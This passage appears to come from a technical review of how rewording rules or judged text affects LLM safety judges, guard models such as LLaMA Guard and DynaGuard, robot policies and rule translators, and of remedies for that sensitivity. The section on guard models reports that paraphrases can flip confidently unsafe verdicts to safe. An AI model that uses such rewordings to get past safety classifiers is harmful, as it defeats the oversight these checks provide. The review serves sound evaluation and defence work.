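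When a small edit flips the verdict of Claude Haiku, DeepSeek or Gemini, the flip alone is weak evidence that the edit changed the rule's meaning. But none of the five judges confused an equivalent rewording with a large change in strictness.

The large response to strictness isn't clearly a success either. Each record in ASSEBench has two human labels, one strict and one lenient, and Weng and colleagues call a record clear if the labels agree. If the two policies matched the two human standards, switching between them should not change any verdicts on clear records. But switching from the strict to the lenient policy flipped 30% to 68% of the small judges' verdicts on those records. The policies may be further apart than the human standards, or the judges may be responding too strongly to words like "no exceptions". Weng and colleagues tested only two levels of strictness, so they could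 check the direction of the response but not whether it was in proportion to the change. Testing more levels would help distinguish the two explanations.

Text that had no bearing on the rules also affected judges' verdicts. Adding a version number and review notes to the policy flipped 2.5% to 10.5% of the small judges' verdicts, mostly towards "unsafe". These rates are not adjusted for noise, which could explain much of the 10.5% for GPT-5.4-mini.

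### Flips on clear cases

Weng and colleagues called a judge's flip under an equivalent rewording unreasonable if the record was clear, because a judge may reasonably waver only when a record divides human annotators. Unreasonable flips made up 18% of flips for GPT-5.4-mini, 29% for Gemini, 31% for Claude Haiku and 43% for DeepSeek. Leaving out the moved exceptions, which might draw attention to a particular duty, reduced the range to 15–34%.

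These are shares of the flips, not of all verdicts, and they include flips that would have happened without any rewording. For example, equivalent rewordings flipped GPT-5.6-sol's verdicts no more often than reruns did, yet 31% of its flips counted as unreasonable. Those flips aren't evidence that wording affected the judge, because random variation would produce just as many.

A rough calculation estimates the share of flips that would be unreasonable from noise alone, assuming flips are spread evenly over records and rewordings. Most of the judges saw 100 clear and 50 ambiguous ASSEBench records, and three of the five rewordings were equivalent, so their share would be 2/3 × 3/5 = 40%. GPT-5.4-mini judged 150 clear and 150 ambiguous records, so its share would be 1/2 × 3/5 = 30%. The reported shares for GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku, DeepSeek and GPT-5.6-sol are below or close to these values.

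The excess flip rate on clear records alone is better evidence because it subtracts the noise. It was 2.7% for GPT-5.4-mini, 3.3% for Claude Haiku, 3.7% for DeepSeek and 6.5% for Gemini's readable answers, all statistically significant. The rates on ambiguous records were similar for the first three judges. So equivalent rewording changes about 3% to 7% of the verdicts that should be easy.

### The Policy Invariance Score

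Weng and colleagues combine the three measurements into one number, the Policy Invariance Score:

$$\text{PIS}=\max\Big(0,\;1-5\big(0.4\,\Delta+0.3\,(1-R)+0.3\,U\big)\Big)$$

$\Delta$ is the excess flip rate for the three equivalent rewordings combined, with negative values set to 0. $R$ is the share of strict-to-lenient flips that go from "unsafe" to "safe", and $U$ is the share of unreasonable flips. A perfect judge scores 1. GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.70, GPT-5.6-sol 0.54, Claude Haiku 0.47 and DeepSeek 0.28. Gemini scored between 0.03 and 0.41, depending on how one counts its unreadable answers.

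The weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 reflect Weng and colleagues' own view of how serious each failure is. They chose the factor of 5 so that the worst result would come out near zero. With a factor of 1, the best and worst scores would be about 0.94 and 0.81, so the more than 20-fold difference they report between judges comes from the scale.

Because $R$ was almost 1 for every judge and $\Delta$ was small, the score depends mostly on $U$, the component most affected by noise. DeepSeek lost about 0.65 points because of $U$ and only 0.07 because of its excess flips. GPT-5.6-sol did better than GPT-5.4-mini on the other two components and ranks below it only because of $U$, which was measured on a different mix of records for each judge. Even a judge that flipped only one verdict in a thousand would score 0 if that flip was on a clear record under an equivalent rewording. Weng and colleagues also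 publish the three components separately, and these are a better guide for choosing a judge than the combined score.

The rankings also depend on the policy. With a second policy based on ASSEBench's own risk categories, the combined excess rose from 1.1% to 6.1% for GPT-5.4-mini and fell from 3.6% to 0.5% for Claude Haiku. When Weng and colleagues repeated the original test, Gemini's excess dropped from 7.6% to 3.2%, possibly because Google had updated the model. DeepSeek's reaction to moved exceptions was more persistent, at 9.5% in the repeat and 7.2% with the second policy, though only 4.1% on a third collection of records.

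### Rewording policies before a program enforces them

Developers can have a model translate a policy once into formal rules that an ordinary program enforces, much as LabGuard does for laboratory robots, instead of asking the model for a verdict each time. In *TEXT2NGAC*, Habib, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built such a system for access policies, which state who may do what with which data. For example, it turns "The patient's MID can not be edited" into a formal ban on hospital staff editing a patient's identification number.

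Of the 725 sentences Habib and colleagues collected from these policies, 499 allow something and 23 forbid something, so their results are only indirect evidence about safety rules.

One test of rewording used a language model to paraphrase 40 sentences from each of three sets of documents. A second model discarded 10 of the 120 paraphrases because the meaning had changed. A single model then extracted formal rules from both the original and the paraphrased sentences. The table shows the percentage of sentences for which it extracted the rules correctly.

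| Documents | Strict score: original | Strict score: paraphrase | Meaning-based score: original | Meaning-based score: paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital records | 58.3 | 8.3 | 80.6 | 61.1 |
| Conference management | 89.5 | 47.4 | 92.1 | 73.7 |
| Course registration | 58.3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 52.8 |

Under strict scoring, the extracted rule must match the reference answer exactly. The system keeps the verb of the sentence it reads, so if a paraphrase replaces "send" with "submit", the system extracts "submit" and gets no credit. Habib and colleagues therefore rescored everything by meaning, using a program, a language model and finally a review by hand. They accepted synonyms, but not a change in who acts, what they act on, or whether the action is allowed.

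The loss from rewording shrank from 36–50 percentage points to 14–19. Habib and colleagues say that about half of the strict loss was an artefact of the scoring, but by these figures it was closer to 60%. The remaining loss is still considerable, although the loss for course registration could be due to chance.

A different verb is harmless if the enforcing program treats "submit" and "send" as the same operation. If it doesn't, a ban on submitting a file won't stop anyone from sending it. Strict scoring exaggerates how often the model misunderstood the sentence, but it may be the right measure for a system that matches names exactly.

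The complete system adds several more models that rewrite unclear sentences and check each other's results. Rewording lowered its meaning-based score on the conference documents from 50.0% to 42.1%, or from 19 to 16 of 38 sentences. The 95% interval for the change runs from a loss of 21 points to a gain of 5. The complete system lost fewer points than the single model, which lost 18, but it also started from a much lower score in this test. It lost about a sixth of its correct answers, while the single model lost a fifth. The conference documents contain no prohibitions, so the test doesn't show whether the complete system can preserve the meaning of a reworded prohibition.

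### Rewording the text being judged

Guard models are small models that check whether a chatbot's answer is safe to show. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) reworded the answers but kept the guards' safety criteria the same. In one example, a guard gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 but "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 0.41, below the 0.5 needed to count as safe.

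They tested six guards from three families: LLaMA Guard, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma. Depending on the guard, at least one paraphrase changed the verdict for 0.06% to 0.8% of the answers it had confidently rated safe (a score of at least 0.75) and for 36% to 75% of those it had confidently rated unsafe (at most 0.25). The errors were therefore mostly changes from unsafe to safe, in which the guard accepted some paraphrase of an answer it had rejected.

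These percentages count a whole set of paraphrases as changed if even one verdict changes, so they are not comparable with Weng and colleagues' flip rates. If each of ten paraphrases had an independent 5% chance of changing the verdict, at least one would do so for 40% of answers. The measure is useful for assessing the risk from a user who keeps trying new wordings, but it is a poor guide to how often a typical rewording changes the verdict. The groups of confidently rejected answers also seem to have been small, since 35.71%, for example, matches 5 out of 14.

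A bigger problem is the quality of the paraphrases. The same small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, wrote them and checked their meaning. Pinneri and Louizos tested this checker on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. Only 64% of the pairs it accepted met their own standard for similarity. That share rose above 90% only when they kept just the checker's most confident decisions, and the checker then found fewer than 7% of the pairs that met the standard.

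Some of their published examples change the meaning. One guard's score rose from 0.21 to 0.90 when "Don't let anyone in" became "Prevent any unauthorized access." Only the second wording allows authorised people in, so a different score could be reasonable.

Pinneri and Louizos also wrote roughly 20 refusals by hand and checked that they all served the same purpose. The larger LLaMA Guard gave each of these an average score between 0.96 and 0.999 across the prompts, so most verdicts were stable, but in individual cases the score fell by as much as 0.99. Rewording a judged text can therefore cause serious errors even when people have checked the meaning, though the rates for machine-made paraphrases probably overstate how common such errors are.

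### Deleting the violated rule

A judge that ignores the rules can still give stable verdicts, so stability alone doesn't show that it uses them. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) tested whether judges use the rules by taking conversations that violated a rule in a supplied list and removing only that rule. The correct verdict then changes from "unsafe" to "safe", so a judge that follows the list should change its verdict too.

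Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose model, correctly switched to "safe" in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned step by step before answering. DynaGuard-8B, a guard model trained to apply whatever rules the user supplies, did so in only 36%.

Li, Zhao and Xiao suggest that DynaGuard relies on its general idea of harmful content and on the position of rules in the list. The first explanation is incomplete, because when they removed the entire list, all three models called almost everything safe, and their F1 scores for finding violations fell below 6%. If the content alone had been enough to make DynaGuard answer "unsafe", it should have kept doing so without any rules. It behaves more like the invented agent that avoids every hazard whenever it gets any text.

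Some of the answers counted as failures may be correct. After a rule is deleted, "unsafe" is still the right answer if a remaining rule covers part of the same behaviour. The lists in DynaBench, where these cases seem to come from, contain 13.8 rules on average. A person would have to read the remaining rules in each case to find out how often they overlap with the deleted one.

The 64% for Qwen3-4B also needs some caution. Even with the full list, the model judged violations poorly, with an F1 score of only 26.9%. The meaning of the 64% also depends on whether it covers only the violations the model had caught or also those it had called safe from the start. A model that always answers "safe" would pass every case it had already called safe.

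In a test on another dataset, Li, Zhao and Xiao changed only the order of the rules, which should make no difference. DynaGuard's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 74.2%, while the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B stayed at about 77%. The two models gave consistent verdicts across rule orders at almost the same rate, 87% and 89%. By that measure alone they would look equally reliable, but one switched its verdict in 36% of the deletion cases and the other in 82%.

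## Methods that help rules survive rewording

Developers can make a system less sensitive to wording by training it on more varied text or by rewriting each new sentence into familiar wording. They can also translate rules into formulas that a program enforces, or train on rules with small edits that change what is allowed. Most of the evidence on these methods comes from instructions, not safety rules. Any of them can also backfire by making the system less responsive to text in general, so that it ignores changes in meaning as well as changes in wording.

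### Training on varied wording

The most direct remedy is to train a policy on several wordings of each task. Li and colleagues did this with OpenVLA's task instructions. They kept the recorded movements from the LIBERO-Spatial demonstrations that OpenVLA had already trained on, but replaced each instruction with a random paraphrase. Each of the ten tasks had 21 paraphrases. The extra training used LoRA and took less than an hour on one GPU.

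Extra training of any kind might change how a policy reacts to paraphrases, so Li and colleagues trained a control policy for the same number of steps on the same demonstrations with the original instructions. The table shows success rates in percent.

| Version of OpenVLA | Training instruction | Paraphrases from the training pool | New paraphrases | Wrong instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.6 | 47.6 | 57.6 | 2.4 |
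| Extra training, original wording | 82.8 | 50.8 | 56.4 | – |
| Extra training, paraphrases | 81.6 | 83.6 | 83.6 | 2.8 |

Before the extra training, a paraphrase lowered success by 38.0 points. After extra training with varied wording, it made no clear difference (+2.0 points), while it still lowered the control's success by 32.0 points. The loss therefore disappeared because of the varied wording rather than the additional training steps alone. A second run of both versions gave almost the same result (−2.0 points with varied wording and −36.8 for the control).

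Neither version had trained on the new paraphrases, which were polite or conversational requests, so the policy had not just memorised 21 more sentences per task. It still failed almost every time when given the wrong instruction, so it had not become stable by ignoring the text. On LIBERO-Goal, where only the instruction identifies the task, the same training cut the loss from 36.8 points to 4.0, while the control lost 43.6 points.

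At the start of the extra training, OpenVLA was closely adapted to its ten sentences. The model picks each part of a movement from 256 options. It typically gave the demonstrated option a probability of more than 99.9% with the training instruction, but about 7% with a paraphrase.

With the remedy, paraphrases no longer lowered the stronger OpenVLA-OFT's success rate on LIBERO-Goal, but its success rate with the training instruction fell from 100% to 96.8%. The control's rate fell to 97.2%, so most of this drop came from the extra training itself.

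It is less clear how far the benefit extends. One language model wrote both the training paraphrases and the new ones, and Li and colleagues say that human-written wording would be a stronger test. Every task in the test also had its own paraphrases in training, so the experiment doesn't show whether paraphrasing some tasks helps with others, which matters for a benchmark with hundreds of rules. Typing errors, which were not in the training data, still lowered performance by 6.8 points, although the drop could be due to chance.

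The results for π0 are less encouraging. Watts and Cui found that a version trained on reworded instructions did 20% better, in relative terms, on natural requests, but single words still caused the large swings described earlier.

Paraphrase training can also teach a policy to overlook real differences in meaning. The strict human reader in Li and colleagues' study thought that many of the paraphrases changed the task. Some of these were in the training pool, paired with the movements for the original task. If the reader was right, the policy learned to do the original task when given a sentence that described a different one. With safety rules, this could be dangerous. If a developer pairs "After stepping on grass, avoid water" with the cost function for a limit of two steps, the agent learns that a sentence without a number allows two steps, and may apply this to a rule that allows none.

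### Varied text with an automatic check

*In-Context VLA* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to vary text while controlling its meaning. The robot receives a written description of where its gripper and the relevant objects are. Detection tools supply the measurements, and a program turns each set into text with 24 different wordings. Positions may be given in pixels, relative to the gripper or in everyday words, and the same object may be called a mug or a cup.

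Another program extracts the position and depth from each wording and compares them with the original measurements. It rejects the wording if the position is off by more than 5 pixels or the relative depth by more than 0.02. This check removed about 3% to 4% of the wordings that a language model had helped produce, typically because a synonym had reversed a relation such as "in front of".

A policy trained with a single template for these descriptions succeeded in 95.8% of trials with the original instructions and 77.2% with paraphrased ones, a drop of 18.6 points. With varied descriptions in training, the success rates were 97.4% and 94.6%, a drop of 2.8 points.

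Training varied the descriptions, but the test reworded the instructions, and it isn't obvious why one should help so much with the other. The descriptions may have taught the policy synonyms for the objects, which would help when an instruction used them. The average also seems to cover all four LIBERO suites, including those where a policy can often succeed without the instruction, so testing the policy with wrong instructions would make the result easier to interpret.

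A similar check would work for rules. A program could extract the hazard, the limit and the exception from each new sentence and reject it if any differed from the intended rule. But a simple program can do this only for text built from known parts, so the rules, like the varied descriptions, would come from a larger template grammar.

### Why voting over paraphrases failed

Retraining isn't always possible, so one might try to remove the effect of wording while the robot is running. Language models often answer more accurately if they generate several answers and return the most common one. Li and colleagues applied the same idea to instructions by giving OpenVLA several wordings of the instruction at each step and executing the proposed movement closest to all the others. They didn't average the movements because averaging two good grasps from opposite sides could cause a collision.

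The table shows OpenVLA's success rate, in percent, on LIBERO-Spatial. A random sample is a movement drawn according to the policy's probabilities, rather than the most likely movement.

| What determined the movement | Success |
|---|---|
| Training instruction | 85.6 |
| One paraphrase | 47.6 |
| Vote among three paraphrases | 53.2 |
| The paraphrase with the most confident prediction at each step | 57.6 |
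| Vote among four random samples from one paraphrase | 58.0 |
| Vote among the training instruction and three paraphrases | 68.8 |
| Vote among four random samples from the training instruction | 86.4 |

A vote among three paraphrases was not clearly better than a single paraphrase. Adding the training instruction to the vote helped, but this was still 16.8 points worse than using that instruction alone. The vote chose the training instruction's movement only 28% of the time, about as often as picking one of the four at random would.

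To explain this, Li and colleagues split the error into two parts. Suppose $a^*$ is the correct movement and the policy's response to wording $k$ is $a^*+b_k+\varepsilon_k$. The bias $b_k$ is the error that this wording always causes in a given situation, and $\varepsilon_k$ is a random error that averages out to zero. If the random errors are independent, the expected squared error of the average of $K$ responses is

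$$\mathbb{E}\|\bar A-a^*\|^2=\Big\|\frac{1}{K}\sum_k b_k\Big\|^2+\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_k\mathbb{E}\|\varepsilon_k\|^2$$

The second term shrinks as $K$ grows. The first term shrinks only if the biases point in different directions and cancel.

For example, suppose three paraphrases make the arm go 3, 4 and 5 cm too far to the right, and each response also has a random error with a variance of 9 cm². The average of the three has a bias of 4 cm, so its expected squared error is 16 + 3 = 19 cm². Using more paraphrases of this kind would bring the variance (3) close to zero but leave the squared bias (16). The training instruction has no bias in this example, so its expected squared error is 9 cm². Averaging it with the three paraphrases gives 9 + 2.25 = 11.25 cm², which is worse than using it alone.

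Li and colleagues voted instead of averaging, so the formula applies only loosely, but the results fit it. Voting among random samples from one paraphrase raised success by 10.4 points over using the most likely movements for that paraphrase, so some of the error was random. Success was still 27.6 points lower than with the training instruction, probably because of the bias. After the policy had trained on paraphrases, voting no longer did harm, but it didn't measurably help. On OpenVLA-OFT, four wordings also took about three times as long to process as one.

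Watts and Cui got a similar result with a trained selector, which chose among 40 combinations of wording and movement at every step. On instructions written by a language model, π0 succeeded in 22.8% of trials with the selector and 26.0% without it.

Voting across paraphrases of a safety rule could create false confidence. If an agent has only learned the word "lava", it will probably misread "molten rock", "magma" and "liquid stone". It may then cross the lava under all three paraphrases, and the unanimous vote would be no evidence that crossing is allowed.

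### Rewriting new sentences into familiar ones

Another option is to leave the agent unchanged and translate each new sentence into wording it has received before. If the agent has only received ten instructions, a program can replace any new one with the most similar of the ten. Li and colleagues tested how often this picks the right instruction, but did not run it on a robot. Matching instructions by their three-letter sequences picked the right one for 95.5% of 1,398 paraphrases. On LIBERO-Spatial, where the instructions differ only in which bowl they describe, this method was right for 75.7% of paraphrases with a changed sentence structure. Matching by sentence embeddings was right for only 62.9% of those.

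Matching paraphrases to a fixed list of instructions might be useful even if only 75.7% of the matches are correct. If OpenVLA succeeded 85.6% of the time after a correct match and 2.4% after a wrong one, it would succeed about 65% of the time overall, compared with 37.6% when it read these paraphrases directly. It succeeded 79.2% of the time after paraphrase training, which doesn't require a fixed list.

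*Unnatural Language Processing* extends the method to template grammars with many sentences. For a small grammar, a program embeds the new sentence and every template sentence with BERT, then passes the closest template sentence to the trained model. BabyAI has too many sentences for this, so the program chooses a sentence pattern, then fills in its slots. It also compares the noun phrases one by one.

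This method raised average accuracy on human-written database questions from 19% to 37% without any human sentences in training. Feeding BERT's word embeddings directly into the model did almost as well, at 35%. The gain was smaller for instructions. A BabyAI agent followed 56% of human instructions as written and 63% after they were rewritten. An agent with additional training on 2,048 human instructions reached 59%.

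The method can return a familiar sentence that means something else. When the noun phrases got too much weight, it could turn "go through the yellow door and pick up the red ball" into "put the red ball next to the yellow door", which mentions the same objects but describes a different task.

With rules, the main danger is that the grammar has no way to express part of the new sentence. The toy grammar has no exceptions, so the rewriting might go like this:

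For the new rule "Do not enter water more than 2 times unless you have the key," the closest template sentence is "Do not enter water more than 2 times."

Because the exception has disappeared, an agent with the key will now avoid water it is allowed to enter, and the only sign of the error is a lower reward. The opposite error, allowing what the rule forbids, is worse. If the new rule is "Do not enter water more than 2 times, and never after stepping on grass", the closest template sentence is the same as before, so the agent can step off the grass into the water and still obey the sentence it received. Permissions are also lost, because every sentence in the toy grammar is a prohibition.

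A rewriter should therefore be able to return no match when none of its patterns fit a rule. The BabyAI program discards any pattern that has a different number of noun phrases from the new sentence. For a rule that mentions a key, a similar check could discard every pattern in the toy grammar, and the developer would know that a person has to read the rule. A program that always returns the closest match would not alert the developer to this.

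### Shortening rules with a language model

Lou and colleagues ran one of the few tests of rewriting safety rules. They trained agents with and without a step in which GPT-3.5 shortens each rule, using a grid full of lava with one winding safe path. The agents earned similar rewards, but those given shortened rules averaged 3.2 violations per episode, compared with 6.8 for those given the original rules.

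The likely reason is that a rule with a story or a warning attached is less similar to a plain description of the agent standing on lava, so the encoder misses violations. Predictions of violations did get much worse without the shortening step. Training also used these predictions as penalties, so the agents learned from less accurate penalties.

Lou and colleagues trained separate agents for the two conditions and used the same small set of rules in both. They didn't train an agent on one wording and then give it another, so the result is evidence for clearer training signals more than for robustness to new wording. They also ran this comparison on only one map.

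Shortening was fairly safe for these outright bans on a single hazard. But shortening the earlier sample rule about grass, water and a key to "Avoid water" would lose the order, the limit and the exception. With 20 rules, a person can read every summary before training starts, but a deployed robot that receives new rules every day would need some other check.

### Learning which wording works

Watts and Cui used a language model to identify which wordings of an instruction the robot policy π0 handles well. They scored 5,453 pairs of a task and a wording. For eight simulated tasks, the score was how often π0 succeeded. For the other tasks they had only recordings of successful runs, so they scored how closely π0's gripper commands matched the recorded ones. A language model turned these scores into 10 to 20 guidelines, such as writing "plate" instead of "dish". At deployment, another model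 uses the guidelines to rewrite each instruction once, before the robot moves.

The test used 12 tasks that had not contributed to the guidelines. The instructions included 363 written by 37 volunteers, aged 11 to 85, who watched a video of a task and phrased their requests as if for a child, an adult or a robot. π0 succeeded in 23% of trials with these instructions and in about 28% after Claude rewrote them using the guidelines. Rewriting them without the guidelines gave about 25%, so the guidelines accounted for around 3 of the 5 points. For instructions written by a language model, rewriting without the guidelines produced most of the gain.

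Rewriting can also make a good instruction worse. π0 succeeded 36.1% of the time with the benchmark's own instructions, but 30.5% after a model rewrote them without guidelines. There were only 12 of these instructions, so the difference is uncertain.

New guidelines raised π0.5's success rate from 93.6% to 97.8% on LIBERO tasks it had been fine-tuned on. Much of this gain may come from replacing "hot plate", "hotplate" or "burner" with "stove", which raised success by 45 points on about nine test sentences. If all nine were among the 100 sentences for these tasks, this replacement would explain about 4 of the 4.2 points.

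No fixed list of guidelines can fix every case, because a word that helps in one task can hurt in another, as "purple" did with the eggplant. When Watts and Cui asked for guidelines that held for every task, the resulting list changed little and brought no improvement. Asking for guidelines that helped on average worked better.

A developer who adapted this method to safety rules would have to choose the score carefully. If the score is the number of violations, the rewriter could do well by turning every rule into "Never enter water", which forbids more than the original did. Even sensible synonyms can change what a rule forbids. Replacing "burner" with "stove" is harmless if the robot only has to switch it on, but changing "Do not touch the burner" to "Do not touch the stove" also forbids touching the knobs.

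### Translating rules into formal checks

A program can also enforce a rule without passing it through the robot's policy. In LabGuard, a language model converts the rule into a record, which the program then enforces. The record has six fields: the type of rule, the substances, the actions the rule applies to, the condition to check, the severity, and the response to a violation. For a rule against mixing substances with sodium hypochlorite, the record lists sodium hypochlorite and hydrochloric acid, covers pouring, transferring and mixing, and specifies that the program should block the action. The program rejects records with missing fields or unknown substances.

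The sample rule about grass and water would become a formula such as

$$\sum_t \mathbf{1}[\,w_t \wedge g_t \wedge \neg k_t\,]\le 2$$

Here $w_t$ is true if the agent steps onto water at step $t$, $g_t$ is true if it has already stepped on grass, and $k_t$ is true if it has the key. The bracket equals 1 when $w_t$ and $g_t$ are true and $k_t$ is false. Once this formula is in place, the rule's wording can no longer affect how the program enforces it.

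The translator now has to handle rewording. If it doesn't recognise an unfamiliar phrase or drops $\neg k_t$, the program will enforce the wrong rule every time. Yang, Ji and colleagues tested LabGuard's translator on rules from unfamiliar sources. Its score for the condition field fell from 87.5 out of 100 on the random split to 20.4 when the test sentences came from a source missing from training. Another table in the paper gives 36.7 for what seems to be the same test, which is still a very large drop.

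Some of that drop probably comes from new kinds of rules rather than new wording. The scoring also compares words, so it can mark down a correct condition such as "80 < temp" where the reference has "temp > 80". This affects both splits, so it probably doesn't explain most of the difference.

The translator was much better at identifying which actions a rule applies to, scoring 93.8 on the random split and 76.5 on unfamiliar sources. In a replay of 70 unsafe situations, the program caught 58.6% with records from the random split and 58.2% with records for unfamiliar sources. The translator's accuracy on actions seems to have kept the catch rate steady. Once a record has the right chemicals and actions, a built-in check can handle most of the remaining detection, even if the condition is wrong.

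The translator may make more mistakes with exceptions. The record has no separate field for them, so they would have to go into the condition, which the translator got wrong most often. Even with correct records, the program caught only 54 of the 70 unsafe situations. The other 16 needed checks that it didn't have.

Yang, Ji and colleagues also report that fine-tuning the language model used as a translator reduced unsafe events from 39.5% to 23.8% on rules from unfamiliar sources. Both figures are for a robot with a guard, so the difference measures the benefit of a better translator. A simple program that searched for text patterns had an unsafe-event rate of 34.2%.

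A formal record is useful because people and programs can test it before the robot moves. For the grass and water rule, a program could run the formula on the eight short episodes described earlier. The correct formula flags one of them. If the translator has dropped the exception, the formula flags two.

A developer could also translate several wordings of a rule and compare the resulting records on these episodes. If the records disagree, at least one is wrong, but records that agree may still share an error, for the same reason that voting over paraphrases can fail.

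### Training on edited rules

Paraphrase training teaches a system which differences in wording to ignore, but the system also needs examples of differences that matter. A developer can create these examples by slightly editing a rule and working out the new correct verdict. In the table, the agent has stepped on grass and then entered water three times. The verdict depends on the rule and on whether the agent has the key.

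| Rule | With the key | Without the key |
|---|---|---|
| After stepping on grass, do not enter water more than 2 times unless you have the key. | Allowed | Violation |
| Once you've been on grass, two steps onto water is your limit, unless you've got the key. | Allowed | Violation |
| After stepping on grass, do not enter water more than 2 times. | Violation | Violation |
| After stepping on grass, do not enter water more than 2 times if you have the key. | Violation | Allowed |
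| After stepping on grass, do not enter water more than 5 times unless you have the key. | Allowed | Allowed |

The second rule is a paraphrase of the first, and the other three are near misses. A judge that has memorised the first rule and never reads the text gets all four verdicts right in the first two rows, so a test with only paraphrases would give it a perfect score. In the last three rows, it gets only two of six right.

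Some edits should leave a verdict unchanged. For example, removing the exception makes no difference to an agent without the key. If every edit in the training data reversed the verdict, a model could learn to change its answer whenever the text changed, without working out what the change meant.

Template grammars simplify such training, because the program that edits the rule can also edit the cost function. But if the program only changes numbers, the model may learn to rely on the numbers and ignore words such as "unless". The edited rules also need varied wording. If every paraphrase keeps the original meaning and every near miss uses template wording, a model can learn that unfamiliar wording always means the usual rule. It would then pass tests of both kinds and still misread a near miss in new words.

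DynaGuard's poor results when the violated rule was deleted suggest that guard models need this kind of training or something equivalent.

### Near-miss tests for every remedy

The wrong-instruction test is a start, and OpenVLA passed it after paraphrase training. But the test only measures whether a policy can distinguish ten familiar tasks. A policy that can do this could still miss a small change within one task.

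The paraphrases that Li and colleagues' human reader rejected provide some data on smaller changes. On LIBERO-Goal, OpenVLA-OFT lost 17.3 points on the rejected paraphrases and 8.6 on the accepted ones. A policy that responded to the changes by doing something other than the original task would be expected to lose more on the rejected ones. On LIBERO-Spatial, OpenVLA after paraphrase training lost only 1.9 points on the rejected paraphrases and gained 4.9 on the accepted ones. It may have stopped responding to real changes in the task, or the reader may have been too strict about descriptions of bowls. Li and colleagues conclude that their data can't show which explanation is right. A test with deliberately edited instructions, each with its own definition of success, could distinguish between them.

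Rewriters and translators need the same test, which can be run without a robot. The tester can feed in pairs of rules that have similar wording but different meanings, and count how many pairs come out identical. If "Do not enter water more than 2 times" and "Do not enter water more than 5 times" both become "Avoid water", an agent that receives only the output can't recover the original limit.
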